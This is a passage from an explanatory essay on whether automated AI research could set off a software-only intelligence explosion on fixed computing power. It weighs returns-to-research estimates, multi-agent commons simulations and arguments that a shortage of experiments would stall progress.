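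*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies collapse using GovSim, a simulation built around shared resources. In one version, five agents fish for twelve months in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double in number, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

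If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and the fishery can last forever. If each takes 12 tons, only 2 more, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty the lake in the third.

Most of the fifteen models that Piatti and colleagues tested failed, many of them in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 53.3 per cent of runs. When a greedy newcomer joined four established agents, the rate fell to 33.3 per cent. These percentages correspond to 8 and 5 successes out of 15, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The agents did significantly better when their instructions stated what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. Much better models now exist, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

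Later studies suggest that more capable agents do not reliably solve the problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that stronger reasoning does not consistently produce cooperation, and that capable models can fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by doing so. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a 2025 simulation, SanctSim, in which agents could pay to punish those who did not contribute. Reasoning models avoided paying to punish and contributed less, which left both the group and the individual agents worse off.

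*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger groups using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies in plain language, some meant to serve the group and others the individual, and then turned them into computer programs. The programs played three games in groups of 4 to 256. In one game they harvested a shared resource, and if they all harvested the maximum in a single round, they would destroy it permanently.

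The researchers also simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude chosen by higher-scoring users. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total welfare ended up low, even though each user was trying to do better.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could change both how much they caught and the rules of their society. They could fine members for taking too much, transfer resources or exile someone. As resources became scarcer, the agents sacrificed one another and sometimes themselves. How readily they did so depended on how scarce resources were and on one sentence in the researchers' framing of the situation. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to Hutter's virtual society because the agents could reorganise themselves, although they could not redesign their own minds.

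The experiments support only half of Hutter's judgement. They show that a population of AIs can change or collapse suddenly while its members' abilities stay the same. They cannot show whether AIs that improved their own software would set off an explosion, because none of the experiments let AIs do this. The collapses in the fishing games also depend on a resource that runs out, which compute does not.

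### Telling a transition from an explosion

To tell a sudden transition from an intelligence explosion, observers would first need to know whether individual agents are becoming more capable. On a fixed machine, an agent can seem to improve by taking compute from others, so a fair test gives each generation the same compute and problems. Agents that switch from one name to another would show no improvement on this test. A society could also become more capable through better organisation while its members stayed the same, so observers would need to test the whole society too.

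They would also need to check whether each gain speeds up the next. In a runaway, each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas in one of Hanson's growth modes, doublings take equally long. Steady growth could still be an explosion. If the ability of AIs doubled every month in some meaningful sense, they could soon be far beyond human level.

Finally, the change may stop at a new level, and its importance then depends on how far that level is above the human one. A group that adopts a new name has changed but is no more capable than before. AlphaZero, by contrast, stopped improving only after it had far surpassed the best human players.

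A runaway, a jump to a faster steady rate and an approach to a limit can look alike in their early phases. During the industrial revolution, the world economy doubled faster and faster before it approached a steady rate, so for a time a jump between growth modes looked like a runaway. Suppose that the ability of AIs on a fixed machine doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three. At month 21, this record is consistent with three outcomes. If the intervals keep halving, ability will become infinite three months later. If the society is moving to a new steady rate, the next doubling and every one after it might take three months. If the software is close to its limit, ability will never double again.

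## The case that AI software can improve itself ever faster

With computing power fixed, two opposing effects determine whether each doubling of AI ability comes sooner than the last. Better AI systems do research faster, which shortens the time to the next doubling. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. People who expect a software-only explosion think the gain in research speed will outweigh the growing difficulty.

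### Yudkowsky's argument

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for the loop that Good had described. In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the idea with Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that human brains have stayed much the same throughout history while their discoveries accumulated, whereas an AI system that redesigned itself would make discoveries that also improved the mind that made them. He expected such a loop either to stop quickly or to keep accelerating. He thought steady growth was unlikely because the gains would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small innovations spread across the economy, so he doubted that a single AI project could get far ahead of everyone else.

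In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what return a mind would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. Human evolution was one of his main examples. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size within a few million years, and he saw no sign that each gain in ability required more selection pressure than the last. This is weak evidence about fixed computing power, because a bigger brain is more like a bigger computer than a better program. Yudkowsky also drew on chess programs and economic growth, and he thought an explosion might last years or only seconds. But he had no direct measurement of how quickly AI research gets harder as it advances.

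### AI systems as the research workforce

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, rely on data from machine learning instead. They assume that AI systems can do every part of AI research, including choosing the questions, running the experiments and training the next system. The research workforce is then software running on the AI company's own computers. Any gain in efficiency gives the company a larger or faster workforce to look for the next improvement.

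A feedback loop like this need not be explosive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which already power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. Each discovery also uses up an opportunity, because it can't be made again. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two relatively easy gains that AI researchers have already made. They removed duplicated text from training data, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

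Even so, AI software has improved quickly. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how long researchers took to halve the compute needed for a given result. In image recognition, the compute needed for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or halved about every 16 months. For language models, it halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The shortest halving time was 25 days, for a system that plays the video game Dota, although that estimate is rougher and covers a shorter period. Algorithms outside AI have improved less consistently. In one analysis of performance on large problems, nearly half of the types of algorithm had barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year.

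Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models, which they consider the most likely basis for automated researchers. They settle on a doubling time of about six months, a compromise between two estimates. The 8-month figure leaves out refinements that developers make after the main training, such as fine-tuning. The other figure, about 4 months, is based on the price of running models, so it includes savings from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. The core of their case is the conclusion, drawn from evidence of this kind, that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

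### The condition for acceleration

The reason this comparison matters comes from an equation that Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adapt from the economics of innovation. In Johansen and Sornette's equation for the growth of knowledge, the number of researchers was constant. Here it grows with the software. If S is the level of software and R is research effort, then, leaving out some constants,

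dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L is the labour of the AI researchers, C is the compute available for experiments, and a is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 52 per cent. The exponent β reflects how quickly improvements get harder to find, and α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. When α is 0.5, labour and experiments count equally.

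On a fixed machine, C stays constant. Once AI does all the research, L rises in proportion to S, so research effort is proportional to S^α. Substituting this into the first equation makes dS/dt proportional to S^(1+λα−β). Dividing by S gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to S^(λα−β). Faster growth means a shorter doubling time, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if λα is greater than β, or in other words if

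r = λα/β

is above 1. This r is the returns to research: the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles.

Davidson and Houlden's median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so r is 1.2. When the software doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, but research effort rises by only 41 per cent because the compute for experiments has not grown. Duplicated work reduces the gain in research output to 23 per cent. But the next doubling requires only 19 per cent more output than the last, so it takes about 3.4 per cent less time.

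Now suppose that the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster, with β at 0.5, so that r is 0.6. The next doubling requires 41 per cent more output, but the workforce still produces only 23 per cent more, so the doubling takes about 15 per cent longer.

These small differences add up. Twenty doublings make software about a million times better. The table shows how long they would take if the first took one month, λα stayed at 0.3 and software had no upper limit.

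| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 116 years |
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 8.4 years |
| 1 | the same | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 3.4% shorter | 15 months |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 7 months |

If r stayed at 1.2, the shrinking intervals would add up to about 29 months, at which point software would become infinitely good. Davidson and Houlden do not expect this, and in their simulation r falls as software approaches its limits. The table also shows that software can improve enormously without its progress accelerating. At an r of exactly 1, it becomes a million times better in less than two years.

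These figures describe what happens after AI has taken over the research. The takeover itself would cause a separate jump in speed. Davidson and Houlden imagine that 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher and that each thinks 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. Their equation implies that progress would become only about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by a factor of only 2.8, because of duplicated work and the fixed supply of experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast adds a larger factor of 5.5, because they assume that faster thinking causes no extra duplication. After also considering surveys of AI researchers, they chose a more cautious median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

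This jump would happen only once. If r were below 1, progress would then slow down again, and the outcome might look more like one of Hutter's sudden transitions than an explosion.

### Estimating the returns to research

Nobody can observe β directly, so researchers infer r from historical data. As Epoch AI explains, the conventional method compares how fast the quality of algorithms has grown with how fast research inputs have grown. If quality has doubled more often than research inputs, r is above 1. The method works best when both have grown steadily, because the growing workforce is then just keeping pace with the growing difficulty.

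Davidson and Houlden start with computer vision, the field with the best data. Epoch AI had estimated that training efficiency there doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then make five adjustments to this estimate.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards | Basis for its size |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 | Small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity |
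| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger machines | 1.7 | Two measurements of progress in image recognition |
| Easy gains run out before AI takes over the research | 1.2 | An assumed distance to the limits of software |

In their first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden double r, because one better researcher may be worth several ordinary ones. The machine learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of the workforce, while the productivity studies suggest 2.5.

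Davidson and Houlden cut r from 3 to 1.7 to allow for the possibility that researchers found many past improvements only because larger machines gave them new things to try. Epoch AI found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months. OpenAI measured progress at a fixed level of performance, which should exclude much of this effect, and found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16, the ratio of the two doubling times. For the last cut, they assume that software can improve by about ten orders of magnitude before it reaches its limit, and that r falls linearly to zero over that range. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would reduce r by about 0.5.

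The adjustments made by judgement are large enough to change the answer. Without the increase for improvements after the main training, the other four steps give an r of about 0.8, and progress would slow down. The value of capability used in the first step matters almost as much. Using 1.7 instead of 2 gives a final r of about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their numbers involve a lot of guesswork. They allow r to be up to three times higher or lower than the median, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance of acceleration at about 60 per cent. This probability follows from the range and is not additional evidence, because they spread r evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, where 58 per cent of it lies above 1.

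Other estimates also fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for chess and vision include 1, while the range for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The language model estimate is the most relevant to today's AI and the most favourable to an explosion. But researchers made the progress behind it while their compute was growing, so the estimate needs the same kind of downward adjustment as the one for computer vision.

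Even a precise estimate of r would have limited value as a forecast. Ord points out that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on the returns at every later level of ability. An r above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but later returns could be better or worse than those measured.

### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

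The equation also implies that enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it means that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do. Progress depends on capability, meaning the share of tasks AI can do, and on efficiency, meaning how much work it does on them per unit of compute. If AI becomes more efficient but takes on no new tasks, the tasks left to people eventually limit progress. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and has unlimited compute, research output can rise at most tenfold when tasks cannot substitute for one another at all. Under the model's central assumption about substitution, the maximum is about 370-fold. If AI instead takes on more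 tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed machine has to spread the same operations over more work, so this cannot sustain an acceleration either.

Tadepalli therefore calculates two versions of r, both of which must exceed 1. He estimates that AI at a given level of performance gets about 2.5 times cheaper to run each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. These estimates give an r for efficiency of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

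Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability using data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long they take people. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before, and he attributes a little under half of the trend to software. The resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

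In simulations that vary all the inputs, both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support one. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of cases. Efficiency is also harder to measure. The estimates of its growth from his four sources range from about 9 per cent a year, counting only improvements that help equally at every scale, to more than threefold a year.

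His model never reaches full automation, which is where Eth and Davidson begin. It also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier. It counts AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task only as a gain in efficiency. This may make an explosion look harder, because an AI system with exceptional judgement about which ideas to pursue might do more than a large number of cheap assistants.

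An explosion becomes easier if research outside software speeds up too. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled research sectors that help one another and an economy whose growing output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. This result does not apply to fixed compute, because economic growth and research in other sectors can help drive the singularity.

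### Whether today's loop is strong enough

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, argued in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but he thinks diminishing returns would prevent a runaway unless someone made a major conceptual breakthrough.

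Naam also doubts that full automation is close. He cites OpenAI's records of how its models perform on real research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. Based on standard tests, he estimates that a leading model should manage four-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability, but on OpenAI's own research the models reached that reliability only on tasks of about 15 minutes. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

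Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that the loop is currently too weak, though by a smaller margin. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In past models, each doubling of training compute went with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the returns to research equal to 1. The loop then sustains itself only if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort, which means that each point on the index has to add about 15 per cent to research effort.

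One estimate of how much each point adds comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown clearly that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research effort by only about 48 per cent, roughly half of what the loop needs.

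Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that is only 2 to 4 per cent a point, which would make the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. That range overlaps with Naam's, although the survey did not specifically measure AI research.

The answer also depends on how fast software is improving. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, as the newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses, and research effort is still tripling, the returns to research are about 2.1. Each point would then have to add only about 7 per cent. The 9 per cent from Anthropic's report would be enough, but the figures from the METR survey would still be too low. But research effort may be more than tripling. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to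 run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

All these calculations describe a period in which people still do much of the research, whereas Eth and Davidson's argument is about the period after AI has taken over the research. From then on, doubling efficiency automatically doubles the research labour a machine can supply. A loop that is too weak today could therefore become strong enough later, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is already getting stronger. But full automation does not resolve Naam's point about diminishing returns, because the loop will still slow down if r is below 1 after people are no longer involved.

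### More labour or more intelligence

An accelerating loop might also produce something other than an intelligence explosion. In the simplest of these models, better software means more researchers of the same ability, so Ord considers "labour explosion" a more precise name than "efficiency explosion".

Eth and Davidson reply that companies can use gains in training efficiency to train a better model, even on fixed hardware. They need not just make the same model cheaper, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the better model may need more compute to run, in which case the same hardware can run fewer copies, and companies must trade the amount of AI labour against the intelligence of each copy.

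Davidson and Houlden cite a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold rise in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each of which thinks four times as fast and is significantly more capable. By this estimate, labour grows 4,000-fold and the rest of the gain goes into ability.

Labour and ability are hard to measure on one scale. Davidson and Houlden convert every gain in ability into the number of extra copies that would speed up research equally. But some discoveries may need an insight that no number of weaker researchers would have. In that case the model could underestimate an explosion driven by gains in ability. It could also overestimate one driven mainly by copies that need less computing power, because they would keep failing at the same hard problems. Ord's view of these models as a lower bound is reasonable if research on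 intelligence yields at least as much as research on efficiency, but nobody has measured whether it does.

Any increase in ability may also be narrow. The loop needs AI systems that are good at improving algorithms, but these systems need not be good at other things. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in tasks whose answers computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI might improve much more slowly at messier work. They add that narrow progress could still spread, for example if a system built to do well on checkable tasks discovered a much better way to learn from few examples.

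The acceleration could also end early if AI can improve only some parts of its software. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part while the others stay the same. Suppose a training run has two necessary stages that each use half the compute. If AI makes one stage a thousand times more efficient, the whole run still needs just over half as much compute as before, so its overall efficiency has not quite doubled, and further work on that stage would achieve almost nothing. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become only twice as efficient. Progress during a growth spurt would accelerate as it would at the start of an explosion, but it would stop at a new level unless AI learned to improve the other parts as well.

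## The case that research stalls without more computing power

In Davidson and Houlden's equation, more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If the two count equally, a hundredfold increase in labour makes research effort ten times as great, and another hundredfold increase multiplies it by ten again, however few experiments the computers can run. Critics of a software-only explosion reject this assumption and think that, on fixed compute, the lack of experiments would eventually stop research from speeding up.

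### Why thinking may not replace experiments

Tom Davidson states this objection clearly in his note on compute bottlenecks for Forethought, though he does not accept it. Researchers cannot know whether a new training method will succeed until they train a model with it. Automated researchers could waste fewer experiments than people do. Once they had eliminated the waste, however, the number of experiments would stay constant, while each new improvement would take more of them because the easy improvements would already have been made.

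Suppose a machine can complete 1,000 test runs a month and half of them are badly chosen. Better researchers could double the number of useful results, from 500 to 1,000. After that, adding even a million researchers would not increase the number, because the machine could still complete only 1,000 runs a month.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a similar argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They would consider a software-only singularity about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input to research. But they think research also needs data from experiments, and that the two inputs are complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

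They offer some evidence from AI itself. Among the software fields they had compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They acknowledge that this suggests experiments matter without showing how far thought could replace them. They also point out that programming tools had already automated much of the coding in research without any dramatic acceleration. That observation dates from before AI systems wrote most of the code at leading AI companies, as they now do according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

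Erdil and Barnett had no estimate of how strongly thinking and experiments complement each other in AI research, so they used one for labour and capital in American manufacturing, where economists had found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7. They wrote that with an elasticity that low, a software-only singularity would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. They consider such a singularity unlikely by default, though they admit that their evidence is too poor to rule it out.

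### The ceiling on research speed

Economists often describe two inputs with a formula called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. With equal weights it is

Y = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In Davidson's version, Y is the speed of software progress, K is the compute for experiments and L is the labour of people and AI systems. All three equal 1 today. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so the factory estimate of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

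If compute stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. When ρ is −0.2, the sum in the brackets falls from 1 towards ½, and Y rises towards (½)^(−5), which is 32. Research could then never go more than 32 times as fast as today, however many researchers there were or however clever they became. If full automation multiplied labour by 900, as Davidson and Houlden imagined, L^ρ would be 0.257, the sum would be 0.628, and research would go about 10 times as fast.

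| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 900 times the labour | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | no limit |

Davidson reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum between about 2 and 100.

Acceleration would end well before research reached its maximum speed. The returns to research, r, depend partly on the weight of labour relative to experiments. Davidson and Houlden hold this weight at 0.5, but in the CES function with a negative ρ, it falls as labour becomes plentiful. At a ρ of −0.4, a tenfold rise in labour reduces it from 0.5 to 0.28. With Davidson and Houlden's median values for everything else, r falls below 1, and acceleration ends, once labour has grown 2.3-fold. Erdil and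 Barnett did not explain their estimate of less than a tenfold improvement, and Davidson was unsure, but this calculation leads to much the same conclusion.

At a ρ of −0.2, the same median values allow acceleration until labour has grown about fivefold. A 900-fold jump in labour at the moment of automation would take research past that point. Progress would be up to ten times as fast as before, or less if the researchers duplicated one another's work, and would then slow down. The transition would be large and sudden, but not a runaway. This result depends heavily on r. If r starts at 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, acceleration continues until labour has grown about 9,000-fold.

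A fixed supply of compute can stall the loop even when there is no ceiling on what extra labour can achieve. Ho and Whitfill (2025) considered this case, an elasticity of exactly 1, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They estimated that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should match its weight in production, which gives labour a weight of one third. Their central estimates of r, which ignored the fixed supply of experiments, ranged up to 1.9. Multiplying by one third puts them all below 1. Using one third instead of one half in Davidson and Houlden's formula would lower their median r from 1.2 to 0.8.

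### Estimates from AI companies' budgets

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of AI companies. They first worked out when an explosion is possible on fixed compute, once AI can fully replace human researchers. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

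| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β is negative, so each improvement makes the next one easier to find |
| Exactly 1 | λ × the weight of labour is greater than β |
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |

When the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. When the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can substitute for the missing experiments, and only the growing difficulty of research can prevent endless acceleration. Even if acceleration must eventually end, an elasticity slightly below 1 could still allow a very large burst of progress.

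Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily use experiments in place of thought should respond by buying so much more compute per employee that compute takes a growing share of its budget. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, it should buy little more, and compute's share should fall. The data are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

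The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. By that estimate, companies used about six times as much compute per employee when wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that larger models require larger experiments. They counted how many experiments as large as its main training runs a company could carry out, instead of counting operations. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

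The two estimates differ because training runs grew so quickly. An operation became cheaper, but an experiment at the scale of the largest models became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If the input that research needs is operations, that share rose as the price fell, which suggests that compute can replace other inputs. But if research needs experiments at the largest scale, the share rose along with the price, which suggests that other inputs can't replace compute.

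Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. The first relies on better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely.

The data are weak in both cases. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of their wage data come from job advertisements. A reader of an early draft calculated that their method put OpenAI's research compute for 2024 at about $30 million, although the company had spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill replied that such an error would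 not bias the elasticity if its size was unrelated to prices, but nobody outside the companies can check whether it was.

One of their own checks is also less reassuring than they suggest. Calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which by their conditions moves an explosion from plausible to implausible. But in the CES function with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would let research go more than 300 times as fast as today. The other checks left the first estimate between 1.5 and 2.8 and the second close to zero or below it.

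Whitfill himself does not treat the bottleneck as established. In a research note for METR (2026), he and Tom Cunningham considered shortages of experiments, training compute, inference compute and data. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Epoch AI's newsletter post on software progress also calls the argument about compute suggestive and the evidence for it shaky.

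### Davidson's replies

Davidson first objects that estimates of ρ are being extrapolated far beyond their data. Economists typically estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them faster or more intelligent. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

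He adds that estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. One explanation is that firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. People take years to do this, but fast-thinking AI systems might need only days or weeks. These are equally good reasons to distrust a ceiling of 6 or 32 and to distrust the ρ of exactly 0 that Davidson and Houlden's own equation extends over the same enormous range.

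His most important reply is that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Software progress then increases both inputs, so the loop can continue even if they are strict complements. If both inputs double each time software efficiency doubles, progress accelerates as long as λ is greater than β. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, each doubling would take 78 per cent as long as the one before.

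Whitfill and Wu accepted this point in an online discussion of their draft, provided that the same advances reduce the compute needed for both thinking and experiments. If the compute needed for experiments falls more slowly, experiments will limit the pace of research. The point also fails if experiments have to grow with the largest models. A more efficient algorithm lets a company run more experiments of a given size, but it also lets the company train a more capable model, and testing ideas for that model takes more effective compute, which cancels out the gain. A company could avoid this by reducing the compute its best model needs instead of making the model more capable, but this would postpone any rise in intelligence.

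Davidson doubts that experiments have to keep up, because researchers might learn enough from runs that use an ever smaller fraction of the company's compute. He also argues that the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If such experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, but it did not. This would be strong evidence if the decline were certain, but in a later exchange he thought companies might have increased their training runs and experiment compute at about the same rate.

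That exchange also produced another historical argument, that compute and labour are not strong complements. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while the number of people working at the frontier has grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, one would by now be so scarce that adding more of the other would be nearly worthless, yet companies pay enormous sums for both. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple CES function and moved his estimate of ρ further towards zero. He thought it less effective against the version based on the number of large experiments, which has changed much less.

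He also considers the ceilings implausible. A maximum speed below 10 seems wrong to him, and one below 30 doubtful. Unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn from smaller ones and improve every part of the software. Chan and colleagues already offer some evidence for better selection. They report that AI systems can in some situations predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work.

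A thought experiment supports his intuition. A company with OpenAI's computers, but whose employees all thought ten times more slowly and whose best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median, would probably make much slower progress. It would then be a strange coincidence for the benefits of faster and better researchers to run out just above the human level. A sceptic can answer that the slow company would have more compute than it could use, while real researchers constantly ask for more, so experiments already limit them. Davidson offered this answer on the sceptics' behalf, but still thought the example was probably the strongest argument against the claim that large experiments are a bottleneck.

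Finally, he argues that the CES function treats research as a chain limited by its weakest link, whereas AI systems may need only one way to make progress without compute-heavy experiments. They might improve training data, for example, or the software that helps a finished model use tools. But the gains from such an approach may be limited. If it offers only a tenfold improvement, progress will speed up briefly and then depend on approaches that need compute.

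Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would not hold back an explosion until its later stages. This is more convincing as a claim about how fast progress would be than about whether it would accelerate, because at a ρ of −0.2 his own median estimate of returns would stop supporting acceleration quite early. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware, and puts the chance of one despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. Erdil and Barnett call a software-only singularity unlikely, and Davidson is not sure he disagrees with them about the outcome.

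### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Delays could also come from sources other than experiments. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI systems are becoming central to AI development, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential because each part of the self-improvement loop loses some of the gain.

One loss occurs because AI can automate only narrow tasks. An AI system can run experiments to improve a single score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. The best human researchers are good at making many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in refining a trained model lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of neural networks but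 never changed his job.

Another loss comes from running many agents in parallel. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four AI assistants, but few people could find useful work for 300. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that limits how much a job can speed up if part of it stays at its old speed. The CES function with a ρ of −1 is the same formula. With equal weights, half the work stays at its old speed, so the whole job can go at most twice as fast.

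The third source of friction is competition for resources. Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of compute for experiments without people deciding how to use it.

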